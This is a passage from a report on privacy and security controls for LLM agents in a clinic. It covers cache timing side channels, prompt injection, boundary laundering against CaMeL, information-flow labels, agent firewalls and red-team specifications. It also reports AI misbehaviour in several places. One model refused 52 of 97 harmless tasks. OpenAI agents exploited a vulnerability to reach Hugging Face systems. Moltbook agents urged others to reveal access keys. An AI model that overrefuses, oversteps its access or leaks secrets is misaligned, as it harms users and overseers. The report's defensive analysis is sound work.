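It seems natural to remove duplicates and then train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the result. The trouble is that the limit applies to the data that training starts from. If one person's record decides whether k other records stay, then two collections that differed by one person before the removal can differ by about k records after it. The guarantee has to cover each of those differences in turn, so in the simplest form of differential privacy it weakens to

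P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^(kε) × P(M(x′) ∈ S)

This is the ordinary guarantee when k = 1, but when k = 256 and ε = 1, the factor is e²⁵⁶, which is too large to be a useful limit in practice.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested this case by adding 256 near-copies of one photo to the training data, removing duplicates with a widely used tool, and training the models with differential privacy. They then estimated the smallest privacy budget consistent with the leakage they measured.

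| Budget that the training promised | Budget actually spent, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

If an insurer initially suspects depression with 1% probability, raising the differential privacy parameter ε from 1 to 7.5 increases the highest probability it could reach from 2.7% to about 95%.

The training method's mathematics and software were correct. The error was to quote the training step's guarantee as if it covered the whole process. An output filter that blocks copied text breaks the guarantee more directly, no matter how privately the model was trained, because the filter checks the original data every time it runs.

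Even so, the researchers advise developers to keep removing duplicates. Repeated records leak more in ordinary use, and differentially private training protects a record less with each additional copy. Leaving duplicates in therefore does large and constant harm, whereas the side channel does harm only if someone exploits it. Their advice seems right for most developers. A clinic that also wants the formal guarantee could remove duplicates only within each patient's own records. One patient's data then can't cause the removal of another's, so a guarantee calculated per patient still holds, but standard phrases repeated across patients would stay in.

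### Timing signals from shared caches

A system's response time can also reveal data. Before a language model writes anything, it computes a set of numbers for every token of the request. Servers cache these numbers and reuse them when a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. This saves a lot of computation because many requests begin with the same long instructions. But if a provider shares the cache among its customers, an unusually fast first word suggests that someone else recently sent a request with the same opening.

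*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes earlier research in which ordinary customers used such delays to recover parts of other people's requests. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that caches that reuse work for requests with a similar meaning also produce measurable differences in speed, so the risk extends beyond requests with identical openings.

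Giving each customer a separate cache closes the leak between customers but gives up the savings from sharing. In Yan and Zhang's tests at moderate load, separate caches raised the typical wait for the first word by about 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters. On smaller models, the wait grew several-fold as load increased. Delaying every reply to match an uncached one would be no better, because it would give up caching's reduction in the wait, which can be as much as 73%.

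Another approach, SafeKV, classifies cached text as sensitive or not and separates only the sensitive part. Private text that the classifier misses stays exposed, and false alarms slow down harmless requests.

Yan and Zhang's own system, Mirage, monitors user behaviour instead. Someone guessing at hidden text has to try many continuations of the same opening, which ordinary users rarely do.

1. The software counts the new continuations that follow each sensitive opening, and the count fades with time.
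2. While the count is low, replies go out at full speed.
3. Once the count passes a limit, the software delays replies by an amount drawn from the normal range for uncached requests.
4. It shifts the entire reply by the same amount, so that the gaps between words look natural too. Meanwhile the processor works on other requests.

On 500 samples and three model families, Mirage reduced the success rate of three published attacks to roughly that of guessing, and it handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches.

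The design assumes that the secret is long. One measurement reveals at most a few bits, so a secret with many possible values takes many guesses and reaches the limit. A policy number with 100,000 possible values holds about 17 bits, but a diagnosis from a list of eight common ones holds only 3. Yan and Zhang accept that the guesses before the limit can reveal something. An attacker would still need to know all the text before the diagnosis, which is unlikely for a full medical record and more likely for a short standard form.

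Researchers haven't settled on one method. *Where the Savings Go* (2026), a study of the limits of hiding shared cache use, cites at least three other defences from 2026: KVGov, CachePrune and CacheSolidarity. For a clinic, a separate cache is the easier choice. If the first word normally takes 0.4 seconds to appear, a 45% increase would make it about 0.6 seconds, which few patients would notice.

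Mirage must also record which openings people have tried, and it keeps that record outside the cache so that nobody can reset it by flooding the cache with other requests. This safeguard against a leak therefore creates another store of information about what users send.

### Who receives the text that a guardrail checks

Any guardrail that reads messages raises the same issue more directly. The number of people and companies that could see a patient's message depends mostly on where the guardrail runs.

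| Where the guardrail runs | Who newly receives the text |
|---|---|
| On the clinic's own machines | No other company |
| At the company that already supplies the main model | No other company, but possibly more of its staff and another log |
| At a separate moderation company | That company, and any server owner or model supplier that it uses |

Suppose the clinic buys moderation from a separate company and uses it for every check. When a patient writes to the assistant, the moderation company receives her message before the clinic's own software processes it. When the coordinator later drafts a message to the insurance agent, the company receives that draft too, including any medical history the check is supposed to remove. The clinic would therefore disclose her depression to an outside company while trying to keep it from its own insurance agent.

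So privacy checks should run on the clinic's machines. But a guardrail can usually detect a threat without the writer's identity, so the clinic could strip names and policy numbers itself and send only the remaining text for abuse checks. As the redaction tests showed, that text may still contain a diagnosis, and sometimes enough detail to identify the patient.

Outside moderation is also less necessary than it used to be, because the clinic could run many of the guardrails described earlier on its own machines. A probe like the one in Anthropic's later cascade doesn't need an extra copy of the text, but the clinic could use one only if it ran the main model itself or if the supplier offered it. Protected hardware may reduce what an outside company's administrators can see, but it doesn't change what the company's software does with the text.

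If the clinic does buy moderation, the contract matters more than the guardrail's accuracy. It should settle at least these points:

- whether the company stores the text or only the verdict, and for how many days
- whether it keeps flagged messages for longer
- which employees and subcontractors may read them, and for what reasons
- whether it may train its guardrails on them
- whether deletion also covers backups and copies held by subcontractors

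A promise not to train on customers' data settles only the fourth point. A company can keep that promise and still store every message for months, or let staff read messages its guardrail flags.

The clinic keeps its legal duties when it hands over the text. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) point out that organisations using third-party components may still decide how personal data is processed and bear the corresponding responsibility.

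### Keeping records to catch misuse

A guardrail could read a message, return a verdict and keep nothing, but operators keep records because some misuse shows up only over time, because they need examples to correct the guardrail's mistakes, and because a user may dispute a refusal. How much they have to keep depends on the purpose.

| What the guardrail's log contains | What the operator can do with it | What a thief would get |
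|---|---|---|
| Full text of every message | Apply new rules to old conversations | Everything that patients wrote |
| Full text of flagged messages | Review alarms and complaints | Mostly harmless messages |
| User, verdict, rule and time | Count alarms and notice a broken guardrail | Who triggered which rule |
| Fingerprint of every message | Recognise repeated messages | A way to test guesses about what someone wrote |

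Storing only fingerprints, which contain no readable text, does not always keep users' data private. The image defence above stored only fingerprints and still revealed what other users had sent.

A log's size grows in proportion to how long the operator keeps each message. Suppose the guardrail that wrongly flagged 9,999 of a million requests received a million requests every day. If the operator kept flagged messages for 30 days, the log would hold about 300,000 harmless messages at any time. If the operator kept them for two years, it would hold about 7.3 million. A thief or a curious employee could read all of them, including many of the most sensitive messages, because guardrails tend to flag questions about overdoses or abuse.

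Short retention has a drawback too. If someone collects the four parts of a harmful task 20 days apart, a log that goes back 30 days never contains more than two of them, so no detector that relies on the log could detect the whole task. Such slow misuse may be rare, but monitoring across conversations is meant to catch it.

An operator could delete the conversations and keep only conclusions. Magnet's list of what each user has obtained would work this way. It takes up far less space than the messages and would reveal much less about the user's health or family. But the conclusions would be suspicions about named people, and nobody could check them after the operator deleted the conversations. If the system wrongly marked a nurse as collecting information about poisons, she couldn't point to the training course she had mentioned at the time.

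The clinic, which keeps conversations briefly and bare records for longer, would therefore need an exception that keeps the text behind an active suspicion until somebody has reviewed it. The user should be able to see and challenge that text. However, when few people misuse a service, most suspicions are false, so the operator would mostly be keeping innocent people's messages the longest. A time limit on reviews would help.

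### The Council of Europe's draft guidelines

The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union, has been drafting guidelines on these conflicts. It administers Convention 108, a 1981 data protection treaty, and its modernised version, Convention 108+. The guidelines explain how the treaty applies to chatbots and agents. They add no new legal obligations, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*.

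The draft of 12 May 2026 acknowledges the conflict between monitoring and privacy. For example, monitoring an AI companion for safety requires access to conversations, which undermines users' expectations of privacy. The Council of Europe also notes that strict data minimisation can make discrimination harder to detect, and that more openness about a system can expose its weaknesses.

The draft doesn't say how long an operator may keep a conversation. It asks operators to assess such trade-offs before they start, document the decision and revisit it while the system is in use. Technical performance and cost alone can't justify that decision. If a serious risk to people's rights remains, protecting those rights comes first, and the operator may have to restrict a function or give it up.

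Several passages in the draft apply to guardrail logs. The draft treats prompts, uploaded documents, retrieved records and usage logs as data that often links to identifiable users. It warns that operators may collect this data to run a service and later reuse it for improvement or retraining, which blurs the original purpose. It also recognises that deletion is complicated when copies are in logs, memory and several companies' systems. But it recommends monitoring and auditing as safeguards, so an operator that follows this advice will create some of the records it has to limit.

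A later draft, dated 26 August, is more specific about agents. According to Rijo, it states that a system may be processing personal data in its intermediate steps even if the first input and final output contain none. That would cover a guardrail that reads a medical record and removes it. The draft recommends an inventory of every model, tool, memory store and data flow, and credentials that give each agent only the access its task needs. It also says that someone with real authority to stop an agent should review any significant or irreversible action before the agent takes it. When an operator retires a system, it should revoke the system's credentials so that connected services stop processing data.

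The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines* (2026), reads the May version as a structured warning that many common designs fit poorly with long-standing data protection principles. This description is fair. The clinic could use the draft to identify the decisions it has to justify, but the draft is limited because it contains few numbers to copy into a contract.

The treaty's committee was still working on the guidelines in June and planned to adopt them in November, according to the Council of Europe's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026). Adoption was still unconfirmed in early December 2026, so the clinic should treat the guidelines as a draft for now.

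## Controlling which component receives which data

Most of the safeguards described so far have to recognise something in a text, such as a harmful request or a patient's name. The clinic can also decide in advance which component may receive which data, and enforce this with ordinary software. If the insurance agent cannot receive a diagnosis, no safeguard has to detect a paraphrase of one. There are five main ways to do this.

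| Safeguard | Who sets the rule | Where it applies | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate permissions and memory | The clinic's administrators | At each database, tool and memory store | An agent that passes on data it may read |
| Labels that travel with the data | Whoever labels the data, and the developer who writes the policy | Before each tool call | Wrong labels, and hints in what the agent does |
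| A policy for each task | A language model, from the user's request | Before each tool call | A policy that misjudges the task |
| Filters between owners | A language model, from past conversations | On messages from outside and on the user's own data | False information in a valid format |
| Protected hardware | The clinic, by choosing which software to trust | In the processor | Trusted software that sends data to the wrong place |

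### Separate permissions and memory

In the clinic's original design, the database returns the patient's entire record to the coordinator. The administrators could instead give the coordinator a database account that returns only the patient's name, contact details, policy number and type of visit. The insurance agent would have no database account, only a credential for the insurer's tool. If someone tricked the coordinator into requesting the patient's psychiatric history, the database would still reject the request.

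Access to memory also needs to be limited. Ogundoyin and Ikram's comparison of frameworks suggested that placing agents further apart does little if they all read from the same state. The clinic could keep separate notes for each agent and delete the insurance agent's notes after every booking.

The separation has to cover every route between the agents, including unintended ones. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico et al., 2026) cites a 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents communicated through shared channels and exploited a vulnerability to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

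Permissions also don't control what an agent does with data once it has it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares access control to a gate because it only allows or denies an agent's use of a resource. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent with permission to send email, which a planted instruction can cause to send private data in a message that looks ordinary.

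The clinic's coordinator has the same problem if it needs the diagnosis for one purpose, such as choosing a doctor. It is allowed to read the diagnosis and to write to the insurance agent. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they allow the coordinator to leak the diagnosis.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control tracks data after an agent has received it. Each piece of data carries a label, and a fixed program reads the labels to decide whether to allow a transfer. A confidentiality label can list who may read the data. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, which matters for prompt injection. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses both kinds of label.

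When a system combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the patient, the clinic and the insurer may all read her policy number, the type of visit and the date, but only the patient and the clinic may read her diagnosis of depression. In the simplest version of the system, a booking would go like this:

1. The database returns her record with a label on each field.
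2. The coordinator reads the whole record, so its own label shrinks to the patient and the clinic.
3. The coordinator writes to the insurance agent and mentions only the policy number, type of visit and date. The software can't tell which parts of the record influenced the model's words, so the message gets the coordinator's label.
4. The insurance agent reads the message and takes on the same label.
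5. The insurance agent proposes a call to the insurer's tool. The program finds that the insurer isn't among the permitted readers and refuses.

The diagnosis is safe, but the program has stopped a booking even though no component did anything wrong. Researchers call this label creep. If the insurance agent keeps its memory, it also keeps its label, so its queries about the next patient will fail too.

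FIDES reduces label creep by keeping data out of the model's context. When a tool returns a value with a stricter label than the conversation so far, the software stores the value in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The coordinator can then pass on the policy number's variable without reading the number, which the software fills in when it makes the call. The software allows the call because the coordinator's label hasn't changed and the insurer may read policy numbers. It would block a call containing the variable with the diagnosis.

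Sometimes the model needs information about a hidden value to choose its next step. FIDES can send the value to a second model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The developer may then let the answer influence the agent, since a yes or no leaves almost no room for a planted instruction. This reasoning works less well for privacy, because a yes or no can still reveal sensitive information, such as whether a patient has had depression.

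The protection depends on correct labels. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes that the people the data concerns could set the labels, or that software could infer them from tools and existing access lists. A clinic would probably start from its access lists, since few patients would label their own records. It would also need to label each field separately, because one label for the whole record would block the policy number along with the diagnosis. Free-text notes are harder to label, since one sentence can mention a knee problem, a drug and a divorce.

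Labels also don't cover everything an observer can learn. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES controls direct transfers of data, but not what someone can infer from which tools an agent calls and in what order. If the clinic's assistant contacts a psychiatric unit whenever a record mentions depression, the contact reveals the diagnosis even if the message is empty. Their model also excludes timing.

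### What FIDES prevents and what it costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses prompt injection attacks and has 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. These results are for agents running on GPT-4o, and the percentages show how many tasks the agents completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
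|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completes 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no protection. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent runs under the same checks.

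A stronger model recovers part of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other losses are intentional. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

The zero in the last column also depends on how Costa and colleagues labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real clinic can't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it would have to either label far more data as untrusted, which would let its system complete fewer tasks, or accept some risk. The tests also created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, so they measure protection against hijacking better than they measure privacy.

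In FIDES, which Costa and colleagues designed, the language model chooses which calls to propose and which variables to open, but a fixed program decides whether a call runs. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* misdescribes this design when it criticises FIDES for leaving all policy enforcement to the model, which would let an attacker persuade the model to allow a call it should refuse.

A refusal disrupts a task less if the agent can find a permitted way to finish it. In *APPA* (2026), the program checks labels and suggests remedies when it blocks an action. None of 720 attacks succeeded, and agents completed 64% to 77% of tasks. With the controls open, they completed 90% to 92.5%, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. On a second benchmark, task completion fell to 35% without the remedies, so an assistant that only refused would probably be of little use to a clinic.

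### How far labels spread

Gregory and colleagues simulated label creep to find out how much a better arrangement of agents could reduce it. They generated random tasks of 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and divided the calls among agents. An agent that touched sensitive data kept the sensitive label permanently. They measured loss as the share of calls that brought in sensitive data or ran after the agent had acquired the label. Because the simulation used no language model, they could run ten million tasks for each arrangement.

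Labels spread least when agents could contact each other directly, because an agent that forwards messages picks up the label of everything it forwards. Across nine arrangements, denser connections went with lower loss (correlation −0.96). With five agents and four sensitive calls, a star, in which every message goes through a coordinator, lost about 5 percentage points more than direct connections. A hierarchy lost about 4 points more and a ring about 3.

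This finding is compatible with Liu and colleagues' advice to use sparse arrangements because the two concern different problems. An extra connection gives an agent another way to over-share if there are no labels. When labels are used, the program already blocks the forbidden transfer, and extra connections let permitted data bypass agents that have seen something sensitive. In the clinic, the database could send the policy number straight to the insurance agent instead of through the coordinator.

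Someone has to monitor direct connections, and five fully connected agents have 10 links while 20 have 190. Gregory and colleagues found an easier improvement, which is to give the sensitive tools to a few specific agents. This reduced the loss in every arrangement. The clinic could let only one agent handle medical records. But even the ideal arrangement lost many calls, because the simulation included no way to remove a label.

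Older information-flow systems remove labels through declassification, a deliberate exception to the rule. Someone has to write and defend each exception. For example, the clinic could let fixed code extract a policy number from the coordinator's message and release it to the insurer, because a string in that format leaves little room for a diagnosis.

Researchers are also trying to estimate which inputs influenced an output, so that software can drop the other labels. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels on an agent running Qwen3-8B, and missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. The next-best method removed 38.3%. This may be a good trade, but it means relying again on a detector that can miss flows instead of a fixed rule. At 1,000 bookings a day, a 3.9% miss rate would leave about 39 bookings with a missing label.

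Conservative tracking makes mistakes too. In *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), tracking in the style of FIDES raised a false alarm in 94 of 140 cases where the labelled data never reached the output. It also missed 23 of 40 cases where the data influenced the agent's choices without appearing in its words. On the same cases, the paper's own method, NeuroTaint, raised 1 false alarm and missed 3. But on 14 harmless cases with several sources or overlapping topics, NeuroTaint flagged all 14, while the FIDES-style tracking flagged 9.

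### Plans that outside text can't change

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads outside text but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and checks each tool call against the policy before executing it.

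To book an appointment, the program might fetch the policy number, query the insurer and reserve a slot if the answer is yes. The insurer's answer can determine which branch runs, but it can't add a step that sends the patient's record somewhere else, because the program was complete before the answer arrived.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. That result is for a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues gave each agent in a group its own CaMeL and found that the group as a whole was not secure.

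The weakness is at the boundary between agents. Suppose a medical record contains a planted instruction. The coordinator's planning model never sees the record, so the instruction can't affect it. But if the coordinator's program inserts text from the record into its request to the insurance agent, that agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so the planted text becomes an instruction rather than data. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and demonstrated it on a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL correctly.

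The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, separates each request into instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's planning model never receives the data. The record of where each value came from also passes between agents, so the clinic could still enforce a rule about diagnoses two agents later.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and measured how many harmless tasks each version completed.

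| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeed with no CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even though they were harmless, and its task completion figures exclude them. With CaMeL in each agent, at most 0.5% of attacks succeeded on any model, and with multi-CaMeL, none succeeded in 949 attempts per model.

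The models that handled the restrictions best also had the least to gain from them. GPT-5.5's task completion rate was about 21 percentage points lower with multi-CaMeL, although no attack had succeeded without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the lack of successful attacks may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks, because attackers who adapt have had some success against every leading model tested. The case for using CaMeL with a current model therefore depends on attacks that this benchmark doesn't contain.

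On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the scores of three of these four models by less than it had on the first. GPT-5.5, for example, fell from 87.5% to 79.5%. But Claude Fable 5 fell by more than before, from 88.4% to 67.9%. Most failures on both benchmarks occurred because the agent committed to a plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds an unexpected result, while a CaMeL agent can only follow the branches that its planner wrote in advance.

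Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off rules about private data in all of these tests, because the results would have depended on which rules they chose. The table therefore shows only the loss from protecting the plan, and a clinic that also forbade certain transfers would complete fewer tasks. One known limitation of the interpreter is that it can miss a dependency when a value results indirectly from an untrusted condition.

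### Policies written for each task

Fixed permissions have to suit every task an assistant might perform. A clinic's assistant may need to send a patient's medical history when it refers her to a specialist, but must not send it when it checks her insurance cover. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) propose that a language model write a new policy for each request and that fixed code enforce it.

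The Conseca system gives a policy-writing model the user's request, the tool descriptions and some context the developer trusts, such as the user's name and the company's email addresses. The model returns a policy that lists the permitted calls, the limits on the values in each call, and a reason for each limit. For a booking, the policy might allow one query to the insurer with a policy number, a date and a visit type from a list, and forbid email because the booking doesn't require it. The user can approve the policy before the agent starts work. When the agent proposes a forbidden call, the code blocks it and returns the reason so the agent can try something else.

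The policy-writing model never reads emails or documents from outside, so an instruction planted in them can't loosen the policy. But if the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's email, this isolation means the model has to guess what those tasks are. Tsai and Bagdasarian describe this limit and also point out that the policy can be no better than the model's understanding of what the user wants and what people find acceptable.

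In a test of 20 office tasks, run five times with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion and none under one that forbade all changes. Outperforming the last policy shows little, because every task required a change. The evidence on safety is even weaker, because Tsai and Bagdasarian planted only one email, which asked for security messages to be forwarded. Conseca blocked the forwarding, except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

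A policy of this kind also has to restrict field values. If the visit type is free text, the coordinator could write "knee follow-up, history of depression" and the policy would allow the call. Accepting only visit types from a permitted list prevents this.

The idea is prominent in Google Research's October 2026 report, *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*. According to a summary on the developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), the report came out of a November 2025 workshop in New York, and its main design pattern is a contextual policy engine that checks an agent's actions before they run. The engine would be one layer among protections in the system, in the model and for the user. The report uses contextual integrity as its standard and extends it from privacy to security, but it gives no performance figures.

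Contextual integrity suggests why such an engine could do more than ordinary permissions. A permission usually specifies only who may receive which type of information. A policy for one task can also include a condition, such as "only to confirm cover for this visit". The engine still can't control what the insurer does with the answer.

Google Cloud is previewing a related product, a judge model that can stop tool calls that break a company's rules, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* that a call must also fit the user's original request, and that a gateway outside the agent's code enforces the model's decision.

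The University of Massachusetts, where Bagdasarian teaches, says in *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* that Google's product adopts his and Tsai's design. But in their design, Conseca, a model writes the policy before any outside text arrives, and code applies it. In Google's product, as Faisal describes it, a model judges every call and reads the conversation so far, which may include text from an attacker. That makes it a policy-reading guardrail, prone to the same kinds of error as others of that type.

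### Filters between agents of different owners

FIDES and CaMeL both assume that instructions come from the user and everything else is data. This assumption fails when the clinic's assistant negotiates with an insurer's agent, whose questions and offers are supposed to affect what happens next. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) places one filter on each side of the assistant.

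The first filter handles messages from the outside agent. A language model converts each message into a form with fixed fields, such as a price, a date or a choice from a list. Ordinary code then deletes any field or value that the form doesn't permit, and replaces names with identifiers such as "hotel_3". For example, an insurer's agent could report that a visit is covered and that the patient pays €20. If the agent also said it urgently needed the patient's medical history, the filter would remove that request because the form has no field for it.

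The second filter stands between the assistant and the user's data. It makes details less specific, so a home address becomes "the Paris area" and an exact age becomes "adult". It never receives the outside agent's messages, so those messages can't cause it to reveal more.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the rules for both filters by reading example conversations with two invented users in each field of business, and nobody corrected them afterwards.

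The test is ConVerse, a benchmark of 864 attacks in travel planning, property and insurance. In each attack, an outside agent tries to obtain private details or manipulate the assistant during an otherwise normal conversation, and GPT-5 judges the outcome against prepared answers. These results are for attempts to obtain private data in travel planning.

| Model | Leaks without filters | Leaks with filters | Parts of the task completed without filters | Parts completed with filters |
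|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 7.8% | 96.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 9.2% | 90.5% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 7.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 8.1% | 83.1% | 96.2% |

The filters hardly reduce the amount of work the assistant completes, unlike FIDES and CaMeL. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that this is because the assistant does better with less irrelevant detail and fewer attempts to distract it. Another likely reason is that booking a trip fits into a form unusually well. Across all three fields of business, leaks were somewhat more common, at 10.2% for GPT-5 and 16.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. Successful manipulation of GPT-5 fell from 60.4% to 3.4%.

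Filtering incoming messages protected private data better than filtering the data itself. With GPT-5, leaks fell to 20.7% with only the message filter and to 29.3% with only the data filter. An assistant seems to reveal much less private data when nobody can ask it for more.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also compared their system with a filter that either passes or blocks each item, based on an earlier system called AirGapAgent. On half of the invented users, the pass-or-block filter leaked in 67.3% of attacks and the new system in 5.5%. They credit the difference to generalising details instead of passing them whole. But the pass-or-block system had no filter on incoming messages, so it is fairer to compare its 67.3% with the 29.3% for the data filter alone, although that figure covers all the users. The pass-or-block filter may also have been a weak version, because it leaked 64.6% of the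 data unrelated to the task, which a relevance filter ought to block.

The rules did almost as well on users whose conversations Claude Sonnet 4 hadn't read. With GPT-5, the leak rate was 9.1% for these users and 6.4% for the others. A clinic could probably write rules from a trial with a few patients and apply them to the rest.

Most of the remaining leaks came from rules that were too loose. In one case, the assistant mentioned rock climbing and scuba diving when "high-risk activities" would have been enough. In insurance, a rule allowed recent claims, which contained free text with more details. The same could easily happen with a patient's record.

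The filters can't detect false information in a well-formed answer, so a false price passes. So does an unnecessary add-on offered by the insurer's agent. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing the sales talk may even make a false offer harder to spot. Several general details can also identify someone when combined, as they can after redaction. The method needs a subject with a limited set of possible answers, such as an insurer's decision on cover, so it doesn't suit a discussion between two doctors about a difficult case.

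### Failures in deployed products

In several known failures, data moved where a rule should have stopped it. Integrity labels address flaws like EchoLeak, found in 2025, which an outsider could exploit by sending an email. The email would be labeled untrusted, and once the assistant had read it, the program would block any action that could send data out. Confidentiality labels would also block the leak, because the outsider wouldn't be a permitted reader.

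According to a 2026 report, Microsoft's Copilot summarised emails that were already labelled confidential. The relevant control is a check between the mailbox and the model that reads the label before the text reaches Copilot. If only some components enforce a label, the people who apply it get a false sense of safety.

In July 2026, researchers reported a flaw in Google's platform for building agents. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that someone with a single edit permission could create a rogue agent, and that one compromised agent could take over all the others in the same project. Separate permissions for each agent would have contained the damage only if the platform also isolated each agent's software. For example, a clinic would gain little from giving its insurance agent a narrow role if another agent could rewrite that agent's software.

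Abdelnabi and colleagues cite reports of agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, telling other agents to delete their own accounts or reveal access keys, and of agents volunteering details about their owners' systems. Filters between owners are meant to prevent such failures. The filter on the owner's data would have limited what these agents could reveal, but the filter on incoming messages would be much harder to apply because open conversation doesn't fit a fixed format.

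### Hardware that hides data from its operator

Whoever administers the computer running the controls above can normally read its memory, which matters to the clinic if it rents the machine that runs its coordinator. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory, so the machine's owner and administrators can't read it while software is using it.

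The clinic also needs to know which software is inside. It can find out through a procedure called attestation:

1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
3. The clinic compares the fingerprint with that of a version it has approved.
4. If they match, the clinic sends the patient's record in a form that only that software can decrypt.

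The clinic sets the rule by choosing which fingerprints to accept, and the processor enforces it. If an administrator altered the software to copy records, the fingerprint would change and the clinic's system would stop sending data.

CPDP's *Contextual Integrity for AI Agents*, a conference session on trust in agents, mentions Project Oak, an open-source system that provides such environments. It aims to let outsiders inspect and verify how software uses data and where the data flows. This could complement the other controls. For instance, an insurer's agent might prove to the clinic that it runs a program that deletes the visit details after confirming cover. The clinic could not ensure this deletion through permissions on its own side.

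The hardware no longer protects data once the approved software sends it out. If the coordinator includes the diagnosis in its message to the insurer, the insurer will receive it, even though the hardware encrypts it in memory. Data that the software logs to an ordinary disk is also unprotected. Someone who observes response times or message sizes may still learn something about the data. The clinic also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. It has to trust whoever reviewed the software too, because a matching fingerprint proves only that the program is the one the clinic approved.

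## Testing guardrails against people who try to defeat them

Attestation can prove that the clinic is running the guardrail it approved, but a stranger might still get past it. Developers test for this with a red team, a group of people they pay or invite to attack a system and report what they find. The results mean little unless the developer has first written down who the guardrail should stop and what it should stop them from doing.

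### What a test has to specify

Suppose the clinic wants to know whether an outsider could get another patient's medical history from its booking assistant. It could give its red team this specification:

| Part of the test | The clinic's version |
|---|---|
| Harm | A stranger learns a diagnosis, a drug or a test result from someone else's record |
| Access | The public chat page and an ordinary patient account |
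| Skill | Used to chatbots, but no training in security |
| Effort | Up to 40 hours and €500 per person |
| Success | One correct medical fact about an invented test patient, confirmed by a member of staff |
| Cost to ordinary users | At most one harmless booking in 1,000 blocked, and at most one second of delay |

Without the last row, a guardrail that blocked every message would pass. That row matters most when misuse is rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes a one-week sample of 250,000 conversations, about 0.002% of which contained requests that broke the company's election rules. At that rate, the guardrail from the earlier million-request example would raise about 550 false alarms for every correct one. The 0.002% is based on about five conversations at most, but misuse would be rare even if the true figure were ten times higher.

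The rows on access, skill and effort matter because a guardrail might hold out for 40 hours against novices and fail within an afternoon against a specialist. Two published success rates are comparable only if the attackers had similar access and skill and put in similar effort.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a five-step process for developers of advanced models:

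1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some limit what a user can get from the system, some keep certain people out altogether, and some keep the others effective over time.
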